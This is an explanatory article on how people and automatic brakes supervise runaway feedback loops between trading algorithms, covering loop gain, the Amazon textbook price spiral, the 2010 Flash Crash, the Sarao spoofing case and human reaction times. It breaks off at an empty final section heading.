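# Human supervision of runaway interactions between trading bots in financial markets

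## Automated markets and the people who watch them

A trading bot, or trading program, is software that decides the price, size or timing of orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions. Programs now handle most of them. Goehmann (2025), in *AI and the stock market*, puts the share at 60 to 70 per cent of trades but cites no source.

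Trading bots react to prices and orders, most of which now come from other programs. Sometimes their reactions amplify each other in a runaway interaction, pushing prices or positions far from anything the bots' owners intended. People at trading firms, brokers, exchanges and regulators watch for this and can step in, and automatic brakes can act without them. How well these people can intervene depends largely on how an exchange works and how little of it each of them sees.

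### The order book

For each share or contract it trades, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell. Most entries are limit orders, which state a direction, a quantity and the worst price the sender will accept. A very small book might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.02 | 300 |
| Sell | 100.01 | 200 |
| Buy | 99.99 | 200 |
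| Buy | 99.98 | 500 |
| Buy | 99.90 | 400 |

A trade happens only when a new order arrives at a price that someone in the order book has already offered. The exchange's central computer, the matching engine, then pairs the new order with the best-priced order available. If several orders share that price, it uses the oldest one first.

Suppose the standing orders to buy a stock are for 200 shares at 99.99 and 500 at 99.98, with the next order at 99.90. If someone sells 600 shares at the best prices available, the first 200 go at 99.99 and the other 400 at 99.98, so the price falls by one cent. If the owner of the 500-share order cancels it just before the sale, the other 400 go at 99.90 instead, and the price falls by nine cents. The canceled order had provided liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Owners can cancel standing orders at any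 time, so the liquidity on a screen may be gone by the time somebody needs it. The exchange then publishes the new price of 99.90 on its public data feed, and every other program that follows the stock uses it as input.

### The programs and their speeds

Market makers keep both a buy order and a sell order in the book and earn the gap between them, which is two cents in the example. Their main worry is a stale quote, which is an order left at the old level after the price has moved.

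Execution algorithms carry out trades that investors have already decided to make. A fund that sold a large block in one go would have to accept lower and lower prices, as in the example, so the program cuts the block into small orders and spreads them out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm, distinguishes these programs from investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell.

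High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade all day, acting within thousandths or millionths of a second. Many are also market makers. Others, or the same firms at other times, look for stale quotes, which are orders that their owners have not yet updated to reflect new prices. If the future on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, programs around the world race to trade against any related stale quotes.

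Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Their data were unusual in including failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see the losers of a race as well as the winner. The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The data come from 2015, but the races have continued. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats them as the leading explanation for transactions that arrive microseconds apart on CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange.

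*Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, reports more recent reaction times for futures on the Euro STOXX 50 share index, from January to August 2025. Schlamp works for Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator that supplied the data. The fastest programs responded in 0.08 to 0.33 microseconds. They run on dedicated chips that can hold only simple rules, such as a price threshold that triggers an order. The researchers think this group mainly does market making. High-frequency software, which can run a forecasting model, took 3.7 to 6.0 microseconds. The middle half of responses from everyone else, a group that probably includes most execution algorithms, took 107 to 218 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

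These times exclude the trip through the exchange's own equipment. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) puts the minimum for that trip at 2.787 microseconds and reports that around ten firms achieve times under 2.83 microseconds on the busiest products. The slow group's figure also needs some care because Taibi and colleagues assume that every order responds to the latest trade, and a patient execution algorithm may not have been responding to anything.

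Close timing does not prove that one program set off another. In the market data behind *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), the fastest possible reaction, including the trip to and from the exchange, takes about 29 microseconds, and roughly a quarter of all events follow the previous one more quickly than that. Some of these must be simultaneous responses to the same earlier signal. A burst of orders can therefore come from programs reacting to each other or to the same piece of news, and the two look much alike on a screen.

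### One order, from the desk to the exchange

A fund might want to sell 60,000 shares of the stock in the example. One of its traders would give the whole order to an execution algorithm, which would start by sending an order for 600 shares.

The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from ten countries and the European Union, explains in its *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015) that traders can tune an algorithm within certain bounds, such as by making it trade more or less aggressively, but the algorithm generates the orders. The trader and the desk supervisor see those orders, the shares sold so far and the profit or loss, and either can pause the program. They do not see whose programs are on the other side of the trades or why the price is moving.

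Before an order leaves the firm, it passes through automatic checks called pre-trade controls. A hard block stops the order, while a soft block gives a warning that a person can override. An order for 600 shares near the current price will pass these checks.

The firm's risk staff, who do not answer to the desk, set the limits behind these checks and watch the positions of all the desks together. They or a designated colleague can also use the kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders and stops its programs from sending new ones. They see more than the trader does, but often later. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges and their suppliers. Some firms could not add up their own risk across markets. They relied on exchanges' reports of completed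 trades, which arrived anywhere from microseconds after the trade to the end of the day. In 2015, the Senior Supervisors Group still warned that a large position could build up before the end-of-day risk checks took effect, and that senior risk officers might not learn of a breached limit. Both accounts are old, and European rules now require firms to be able to calculate their exposure in real time.

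The fund's order next goes to a broker, which gives it access to the exchange and, if it also clears the trade, is financially responsible for it. The broker's staff can see everything this client sends through them and can cut the client off, but they can't see what it sends through a competitor. The Chicago Fed researchers found that some trading firms cleared their trades through several brokers, so no single broker could see the total, and that some brokers ran no checks of their own because they relied on the exchange's. European brokers are no longer allowed to rely on the exchange's checks alone. In some markets, they are also getting a better view of their clients' trading. Deutsche Börse's *Initiatives & Releases* announces a data feed for its share markets that will let clearing members, the firms that guarantee other firms' trades, follow all the orders of those firms in real time.

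At the exchange, a gateway checks the order once more and passes it to the matching engine. Control room staff can see every member's orders on their exchange, which neither the fund nor the broker can, and they can suspend a member. The exchange also has circuit breakers, rules that pause or limit trading for everyone when prices move too far or too fast. European Union rules published on EUR-Lex require trading venues' real-time monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds.

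Staff in an exchange's control room can't see the rest of the market. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade American shares, and a position that looks alarming on one of them may be harmless because the firm holds the opposite position elsewhere. A dangerous position can also look harmless. One exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect an out-of-control algorithm that moved the price a lot, but not one that slowly added to its position.

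Regulators can demand records from everyone, which potentially gives them the widest view, but much of that information comes after the fact. For the London race data, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, had to use its legal powers to get nine weeks of messages from the exchange. The final study came out about six years after the trades, though it was research rather than live surveillance. During an emergency, a regulator mostly works through other people, so European Commission rules require firms to keep their monitoring staff reachable by the regulator at all times.

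The order for 600 shares has passed five groups of people, and none of them had a reason to stop it. They would probably have had no reason even if it were one step in a runaway interaction, because each order in such a loop can be ordinary in size and price. The fault is in the sequence of orders, which runs through several firms. The Chicago Fed researchers found that at times nobody had a complete picture of even a single firm's exposure.

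### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop watches programs that act by themselves, and can intervene.

Exchange trading used to involve people at every step. The Chicago Fed recounts that until about a decade before its interviews, most American orders came in by telephone, and clerks wrote them down and passed them on. Everyone who handled an order knew roughly where the market was trading and could judge whether someone had made a mistake. Some mistakes still got through, but there were many chances to catch them.

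The number of orders would have made this hard to keep up. The London data contain about 2.2 billion messages for some 350 stocks over 43 trading days. Each action by a trader produces at least two messages, one into the exchange and one out, so traders made at most 26 million orders, changes and cancellations a day, or some 800 a second. A very large staff might just have coped with that volume, but not with the races to cancel stale quotes or trade against them. A market maker who needs a person's approval to cancel a stale quote will lose money on it nearly every time the price jumps, because a competitor's program will trade against the quote within microseconds. Speed mattered so much that most of the trading firms in the Chicago Fed interviews that built their own systems applied fewer automatic pre-trade checks to some strategies to save time.

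Human approval is still required where there is time for it, but not for ordinary orders. Under European Commission rules, a designated person must authorise a new trading algorithm before the firm deploys it, and must switch a strategy back on after an automatic throttle has disabled it for repeating itself too often. Someone must also sign off before the firm sends an order that its own controls have blocked.

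Monitoring staff remained because an automatic limit catches only the kind of fault that somebody foresaw when setting it. In the Chicago Fed interviews, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (those that trade with their own money), two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one errant algorithm. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. At one firm, the fix for the code behind one incident introduced the bug that caused a second. The sample is small and dates from 2012, so the proportions are a poor guide to today's, but the variety of causes is a good reason to keep a person watching.

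The person supervising a trading program has to recognise when it is doing something senseless within its limits, and then decide whether stopping it would make matters worse. When a market maker leaves the market, its liquidity goes too, and the next seller of 600 shares gets 99.90 a share. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) examines sudden price moves that end within a few seconds, which leaves staff very little chance to make that decision and intervene.

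## What a runaway interaction is, and how the Flash Crash of 2010 became one

In a runaway interaction, two or more trading programs react to each other's outputs, and each round of reactions is larger than the last. In ordinary trading, some programs also sell when a stock falls, which pushes the price down a little more and causes other programs to respond. But these reactions usually shrink each round until they are indistinguishable from other trading. Whether they shrink or grow depends on the loop gain, g, which is the size of one round of reactions divided by the size of the round before.

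### Loop gain

Suppose that a large sale knocks the price down by 0.1 per cent, and that every further round of reactions moves it by g times as much as the round before. The first further round then moves the price by 0.1 × g per cent, the second by 0.1 × g², and the nth by 0.1 × gⁿ. If g is below 1, these moves add up to a fixed total of 0.1 / (1 − g). With g = 0.8, the total is 0.5 per cent, so the reactions make the fall five times as large as the sale alone would have, and then it stops. If g is above 1, there is no such total. All figures in this table are percentages of the price:

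| Further round | Move, g = 0.8 | Total so far | Move, g = 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sale itself) | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.18 | 0.120 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.37 | 0.249 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.46 | 0.619 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 22.5 |

With g = 1.2, the twentieth further round alone moves the price by about 3.8 per cent. But after one round, the two cases differ by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for someone watching a screen to notice.

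At this gain the moves double in size every 3.8 rounds, so the time a supervisor has to act depends on how long a round takes. The doubling time is almost four days if the programs react once a day, but almost four milliseconds if they react once a millisecond.

The gain is the amount the programs sell for a given fall in price, multiplied by how far the price falls for a given amount of selling. Suppose the programs in a futures market together sell 1,000 contracts for every fall of 0.1 per cent, and the book holds enough buy orders that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.08 per cent. The gain is 0.8. If traders then cancel a third of those buy orders, selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by about 0.12 per cent, and the gain rises to 1.2. The market now amplifies shocks it would previously have absorbed, even though no program has changed its rules and no firm has made a mistake.

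Real markets are messier than this simple model. The gain changes from round to round, programs react at different speeds, and eventually the sellers run out of things to sell or the low price attracts buyers. The model fits much better when nobody trades, as happened with two booksellers on Amazon.

### The $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

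Eisen reloaded the page until he worked out the rule. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, the loop gain, so the price doubled roughly every three days. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

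The Register (2011) quoted the same multiplier for profnath, 0.9983, within days of the original post, though some retellings give 0.9963. The arithmetic supports 0.9983. Ten rounds at that multiplier take bordeebook's first observed price, $2,198,177.95, almost exactly to the peak. At 0.9963, the price would have ended near $23.2 million.

Neither rule is foolish by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so it had to charge enough to buy the book from someone else and still make a profit. Either program could have run for years without trouble against a competitor with a fixed price. Together, the two rules kept pushing the prices up, and neither seller had set a maximum price that would have stopped the rise.

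The loop had probably been running for a long time before anyone saw it. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the climb had started from about the same level, it would have taken about 41 rounds, or about six weeks, to reach the $1.7 million that the laboratory first saw. For the first ten days or so, the book would have cost less than $1,200, which is a lot for a textbook but not absurd for a rare one. The loop was slow enough that the sellers had weeks to step in, but they weren't looking. Lowering the price also doesn't change the gain, so the climb would have started again from $134.97 unless one of the sellers also changed its rule.

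Two trading firms had a similar contest in 2019 at CME, in futures on short-term American interest rates. According to Daily Maverick's *Futures Exchange Reins In Runaway Trading Algorithms* (2019), a small market maker, Emergent Trading, had discovered that whoever had the largest quote in the book learned of certain trades 10 to 20 microseconds before the next-largest competitor. Emergent adjusted its program to always have the largest quote, and its rival did the same. If Emergent offered to trade 2,000 contracts, the rival would offer 2,010 a split second later, and the quotes kept growing until they reached a maximum size. Both programs then dropped back and started again, repeating the cycle several times a second.

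The size limit stopped every climb, so prices in this case never ran away. But the loop continued, and its constantly changing quotes increased the exchange's message traffic tenfold over two months. Emergent's founder, Brandon Richardson, estimated that the two firms accounted for 90 per cent of it. He slowed his program only after CME announced fines of $10,000 for excessive messaging. Most of this account comes from Richardson, who had a grievance because he thought the new penalties favoured large firms. Traders quoted in Daily Maverick had seen loops between two algorithms before, but said somebody usually halts them within minutes.

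### Four loops in financial markets

The booksellers' programs read each other's prices directly, but programs in a financial market mostly affect each other through the order book, often without their owners knowing who else is involved. Four mechanisms matter most: selling at a rate tied to trading volume, selling forced by stop-losses and margin rules, market makers withdrawing together, and arbitrage between markets.

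An investor with a large block to sell can tell an execution algorithm to keep to a fixed share of all trading, such as 9 per cent of the volume in the previous minute. High volume is taken as a sign of plenty of buyers, but it also includes trades between intermediaries who don't intend to keep what they buy. Suppose the algorithm sells 900 contracts to a high-frequency trader, which sells them to another, and so on until each contract has changed hands five times within the minute. This produces a volume of 4,500 contracts, so the algorithm adds 9 per cent of that, or 405 contracts, to its sales in the next minute. The gain of this loop is 405 / 900, or 0.45. Each contract would have to change hands more than 11 times a minute to bring the gain above 1, so a volume target will usually speed up a sale without causing a runaway interaction. The danger increases when the falling price brings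 in other traders, because the algorithm counts their volume too and sells faster as buyers are leaving.

A stop-loss order, one of the simplest trading programs, sells when the price reaches a level its owner has chosen. In the small order book from the earlier example, the sale of 600 shares leaves buy orders for only 100 shares at 99.98, and the next buy order is at 99.90. If someone has a stop-loss order for 300 shares at 99.98, it now sells 100 at that price and 200 at 99.90. That may trigger another investor's stop-loss at 99.95, which has to sell to the remaining buyers.

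Borrowed money can have the same effect. An investor might own $100 of shares, bought with $80 of borrowed money, and have to keep a margin (the part that is the investor's own money) of at least 20 per cent. If the shares fall by 1 per cent, they are worth $99 and the investor's own part is $19, which supports only $95 of shares. The investor, or the broker's program, then has to sell $4 worth, about 4 per cent of the holding. Such sales lower the price for everyone else who has borrowed against the same shares.

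Market makers normally dampen such loops by buying what others are selling. But each will hold only a limited position, and many have programs that stop quoting when prices move too far. Because they all see the same price and tend to worry about the same things, they can reach these limits at about the same time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on a model by Huang and Wang in which this happens even without bad news. Staying in the market constantly is costly, so the model's market makers choose to carry less risk than a sudden large sale would require, and then buy only after the price has fallen steeply. Their withdrawal raises the gain of every other loop, since each sale now moves the price further.

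Arbitrage spreads a fall in prices from one market to another. An arbitrageur finds two things that should cost the same, such as a future on the S&P 500 index and the shares in that index, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. If a trader sells a large number of futures in Chicago, arbitrage programs buy them and sell shares in New York. This supports the futures price, and it helps the market as a whole if there are plenty of buyers for the shares. If there aren't, the shares fall too, triggering stop-losses and margin sales that had nothing to do with futures. Any program that sells futures because shares are falling then pushes the futures price down again, and the cycle repeats.

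When feedback loops respond to the same price, their gains add up. Stop-loss selling with a gain of 0.5 would die out by itself, and so would margin selling with a gain of 0.6, but together they have a gain of 1.1, so the selling grows. A firm could therefore test its own program thoroughly, find that the market absorbs its trades, and still be part of a runaway interaction.

### 6 May 2010, by the clock

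The main official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators for futures and for securities. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 that trades only at CME. All times below are New York times.

Traders were nervous well before the crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, mentions worsening economic news from Europe, very high volume and volatility, and sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

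At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it already owned. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limits on price or time. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

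High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts. So did investors who wanted to hold them, and arbitrageurs, who at the same time sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they were willing to and began selling, largely to each other. The regulators' staff compared this rapid trading to a game of hot potato. It created volume without bringing in new buyers, and Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argued that this volume made the selling fund's algorithm trade faster.

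The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much faster. Over the three previous days, about 99 contracts had changed hands per second, or 5,900 a minute. At that pace, an algorithm selling 9 per cent of the volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and take about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. Between 2:32 and 2:45, it sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. If it kept to its target, the market must have been trading at about five times its usual rate. Some of the increase would have happened on such a nervous afternoon anyway, so the hot-potato trades can't account for all of it.

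By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's book, less than 1 per cent of what had been there in the morning. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at CME, the Stop Logic Functionality, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of every trading day. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

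The worst of the crash in individual shares came after this, while the E-mini and SPY were already recovering. The sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in the trading systems of many firms that normally provide liquidity. Before resuming, their staff had to judge whether their data were right, how much risk they were already carrying, and whether the exchanges might cancel the trades afterwards. It was reasonable for each firm to stay out until it knew more. But while some firms stayed out altogether and others offered to buy only at much lower prices, ordinary investors' stop-loss orders were still being triggered.

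Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some were at stub-quote prices. Stub quotes are placeholder orders so far from the market price that their owners never expect anyone to trade against them. Ananth Madhavan, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that the funds that traded at these prices tended to be those whose trading was scattered across many venues. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall, and most shares had recovered too.

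An automatic rule interrupted the slide in the E-mini after 13 minutes. In the share market, automatic rules had left people to decide what to do, and prices kept falling while they decided.

### Who caused it?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the more than 15,000 accounts involved. Their paper appeared in 2017, but an early version supplied part of the regulators' report, so neither independently confirms the other.

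They first identified intermediaries by how accounts had traded on the three days before the crash. An account qualified if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days, on average ended the day with a position of no more than 5 per cent of its volume, and stayed very close to that position throughout the day. They called the 16 most active accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. The 16 High Frequency Traders accounted for about 34 per cent of volume before the day of the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

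None of them could have absorbed the fund's sale. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors building short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building long positions bought. Most of these extra contracts were bought by a group the researchers call Opportunistic Traders, probably because many in the group were arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time. Kyle concluded that the high-frequency traders' positions were too small to cause or prevent the crash.

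The researchers then tested whether the intermediaries had behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in each group's position with price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before. On ordinary days, the high-frequency accounts traded in the direction of a price move for about the first four seconds and had begun to trade against it by the tenth. This pattern did not change significantly while the price collapsed, but the market makers' pattern did.

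The high-frequency traders still contributed, because the gain depends on both how much programs sell when the price falls and how far those sales move the price. A program that sells a little whenever the price falls is harmless in a deep market, but it can have an enormous effect in one that has lost 99 per cent of its buy orders. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. At the pause, there were buy orders for only about 1,000 contracts, down from more than 100,000 that morning.

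They also often took the last available orders just before the price moved. On the days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of the sales that hit standing buy orders. Among the last 100 contracts sold before the best buy price dropped, their share was 55 per cent, and Kirilenko and colleagues found a similar pattern on 6 May. Each time, the price was gone before slower traders could act.

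However, the data show only completed trades. Market makers withdraw by canceling their orders, and an account that canceled all its buy orders without trading would seem to have done nothing. The fall also lasted only 808 seconds, compared with about 73,000 seconds in the three previous days, so the test could have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

The paper's conclusions became milder over the years. In a draft from May 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the unusual selling. In the May 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. The published abstract says only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. These claims are compatible, but people can quote different versions to blame or defend high-frequency trading.

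Kirilenko and colleagues list several researchers who emphasize other causes. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, market makers were unusually likely to be trading against better-informed traders. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the fall, which would have left the futures market to absorb the sale without help from buyers of shares. The data company Nanex disputed that the fund played any role. It claimed that the fund's algorithm only placed sell orders and waited for buyers to accept them, so it could hardly have been chasing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen checked the orders and found that half were limit orders and half were market orders, which accept the best price available.

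A large fall doesn't prove that the gain was above 1. With a gain of 0.8, a sale that would lower the price by 1 per cent on its own ends up lowering it by 5 per cent, and $4.1 billion was a very large sale for a thin market. The best evidence for a runaway interaction is how the fall ended. When trading paused, the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than half of its order. If the order alone had caused the fall, the price should have kept falling when the market reopened. Instead, it steadied after five seconds in which programs could add orders but could not react to each other's trades. New buyers may just have needed those seconds to arrive, but their arrival would also have reduced the gain, by restoring liquidity. The fund's sale probably started the fall and the loops probably turned it into a crash, though nobody has directly measured the gain that afternoon.

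### The spoofing case

Five years later, the American authorities named the trader Navinder Singh Sarao as another contributor and accused him of spoofing (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). Spoofing is placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

The futures regulator, the CFTC (2015), described in its civil complaint a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the E-mini's book at once, one price level apart. The orders were a few levels above the best price, so they were visible but unlikely to trade. Other traders and their programs would see a lot of supply and lower their prices, and Sarao could profit from the movement.

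On 6 May, the program ran for over two hours before the steepest part of the fall. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, Sarao's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the whole sell side of the E-mini's order book. During the same period the price fell by 3.61 per cent. Sarao also placed 135 further sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts each, and canceled 132 of them. According to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015), the program's orders were worth about $200 million and changed 19,000 times before he canceled them.

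The investigators in 2010 had the data to detect the spoofing. James Moser, the futures regulator's acting chief economist at the time, told Treasury & Risk that they had the complete order book but did not look for spoofing because they had not considered it at all. Even people with complete order data and months to study it can miss something they are not looking for.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted the regulator's allegations, as Hedgeweek reported, and agreed to pay more than $38 million. He avoided prison in January 2020 after helping prosecutors with other cases.

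FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* pointed out before Sarao's plea that whether he broke the law is a separate question from whether he mattered to the crash. The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, wrote that Sarao's program contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that preceded the loss of liquidity. According to the CFTC, the 2016 court order against Sarao has a similar finding. This is a much weaker claim than saying there would have been no crash without him.

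Sarao's trading record is a reason to doubt that he caused the crash. The CFTC complaint lists at least 12 days on which his trading moved the price, including 4 and 5 May 2010, but the market crashed on only one of them. That day, his main program stopped about five minutes before the market hit bottom. Sarao plausibly made a fragile market somewhat more fragile by discouraging buyers. As Chilton said in 2010, before anyone had accused Sarao, the crash had no single culprit.

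### What a runaway interaction is not

Several other problems look much like a runaway interaction while they are happening, but a supervisor may need to handle them differently.

A single faulty program, such as the one at Knight Capital in 2012, will keep sending bad orders even if nobody reacts, and switching it off solves the problem. In a runaway interaction, every program may be working as its designers intended, so a firm that checks its own software may find nothing wrong. The fund's algorithm on 6 May falls somewhere in between. It followed its instructions, but most people would now call it a mistake to sell $4.1 billion of futures without a price limit.

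A mistyped order, like the one at Citigroup in 2022, is an outside shock. In the simple model, it takes the place of the sale that lowered the price by 0.1 per cent, and the gain determines what happens next. The shock and the loop are easy to confuse because a big enough mistake will cause a crash by itself, and because canceling the order doesn't stop a loop that has already begun.

Manipulation depends on intent. Sarao wanted other programs to react, and made money when they did. The two firms in the interest-rate futures also posted very large quotes and withdrew them a moment later, which would look a lot like spoofing in the exchange's message records. Emergent said it had no intention of flooding the exchange, and its quotes were real offers to trade. A manipulator can also exploit a loop that somebody else created. Eisen and his friends, who could predict a bookseller's next price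 to five significant digits, soon started wondering how to profit from it.

Tacit collusion is when competitors keep prices favourable to themselves without agreeing to do so. Programs that learn from experience may also be able to do this. They respond to each other, as in a runaway interaction, but their prices settle at a level that suits their owners, so the gain is below 1. The booksellers' prices were also far too high, but neither seller could have earned anything from them.

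Ordinary panic may be the hardest to separate from a runaway interaction. People have always sold because others were selling, and the arithmetic of the gain applies to them just as it does to programs. The main difference is that people take longer over each round, which gives others time to find out what is happening and decide to buy. On 6 May, human and automated decisions were thoroughly mixed. The investors with stop-loss orders had decided to sell before the crash began, and programs carried out their decisions during it. The staff who kept their firms' systems switched off made that judgement under pressure, and it had much the same effect on the market as the automatic pauses before it.

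## Human reaction time against the speed of trading programs

A supervisor's response time runs from the start of a fault to an effective stop. In that time, a monitoring system has to detect the fault, and a person has to notice the alert, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and act. Whether the response is quick enough depends on how fast the harm grows.

### The response time budget

A person takes more than 0.2 seconds simply to react to a signal, according to *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025). Recognising a situation takes longer. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which a chess grandmaster needed about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king was in checkmate. Someone who must also choose and carry out a response, such as a motorist in everyday driving, needs about one second.

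Even these times, which assume that the person is already looking at the right thing, are much longer than those of trading programs. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* gives a figure of 29 microseconds per reaction. At that speed, programs could react to each other more than 20,000 times before the grandmaster realised that she had lost.

Detecting a problem can take longer than a person's reaction time. European rules allow the monitoring systems of algorithmic trading firms up to five seconds to raise an alert. If the supervisor then needs one second to notice the alert and press a button, plus four seconds to diagnose the problem and decide to stop the program, the total response time is ten seconds. Ten seconds would be very fast, and a supervisor who phones a colleague first will take longer.

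### What a delay costs

If the harm doubles at regular intervals, its size when the supervisor finally stops it is

H = H0 × 2^(T/d)

where H0 is the harm at the start, T is the response time and d is the doubling time. The exponent T/d is the number of doublings that fit into the response time. With a starting loss of $1,000 and a response time of ten seconds, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten seconds | Loss after ten seconds | Time until the loss reaches $1 million |
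|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.0001 | $1,000.08 | About 10 days |
| Ten minutes | 0.02 | $1,011.62 | About 100 minutes |
| 0.3 seconds | 33.3 | $10.8 trillion | About 3 seconds |

If a $1,000 loss doubles once a day, it reaches $128,000 after a week without intervention. If it doubles every ten minutes, supervisors still have time to call a meeting. If it doubles every 0.3 seconds, even a much faster response may not be enough. Cutting the response time from ten seconds to five reduces the loss to $104 million, which could still ruin a small firm. Responding within one second would keep the loss to about $10,000, but would leave no time to diagnose the problem.

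Nobody would lose $10.8 trillion, because something always stops the loss from growing that large. A program may reach a limit on its orders or positions, as the two firms competing in interest-rate futures did several times a second. A trader may run out of capital, the broker may refuse to lend more, or a low price may attract buyers.

Once a runaway interaction meets a limit, the harm may stop or continue at a steady rate. A program that keeps making the same bad trade loses roughly the same amount each minute, so a supervisor who stops it in ten minutes instead of twenty halves the loss. The formula therefore applies mainly to the early part of the interaction, before the limit.

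### The argument from speed

Chiodo and Müller wrote their paper as an early statement of a general problem, which they think also affects power grids and self-driving cars. Their case against relying on people to stop runaway interactions has five steps:

1. Programs that are harmless alone can form a feedback loop when they meet, and their owners often don't know what other programs are operating.
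2. Such a loop can grow exponentially, at the speed of computers.
3. People need time to notice a problem, and organisations need more time to approve a response.
4. A loop can therefore do its damage before anyone intervenes.
5. So people cannot be relied on to avert the damage, and programs need automatic shutoffs.

The second step is a thought experiment in which the Amazon booksellers change their prices ten times a second instead of once a day. A book that started at $20 would cost over $2 million within five seconds and more than the annual output of the United States within twelve. The table's doubling time of 0.3 seconds comes from this example. The third step is the suggestion that a company would probably have needed longer than the whole Flash Crash to approve a response to it.

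Chiodo and Müller model the final step, a shutoff, on a nuclear power plant, which automatically drops control rods into the reactor if the reaction suddenly accelerates. The shutoff would only have to contain the problem until people could resolve it. They add that a single participant with a working shutoff can be enough to break a loop. This is true of a loop between two booksellers, but in a market with many programs, removing one lowers the loop gain and may still leave it above 1.

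The fourth step is the weakest. A loop can certainly outrun a person, but how often this happens depends on real doubling times, and the booksellers with ten price changes a second are imaginary. The real booksellers' loop took weeks. The paper's two real market cases, the Flash Crash and Knight Capital, lasted 36 and 45 minutes. Slow approval could still have made a response too late, but that is an organisational problem, which firms can fix by authorising someone in advance. Showing that human reaction time is the obstacle would require real market events that end within about a second.

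### Thousands of sub-second price jumps

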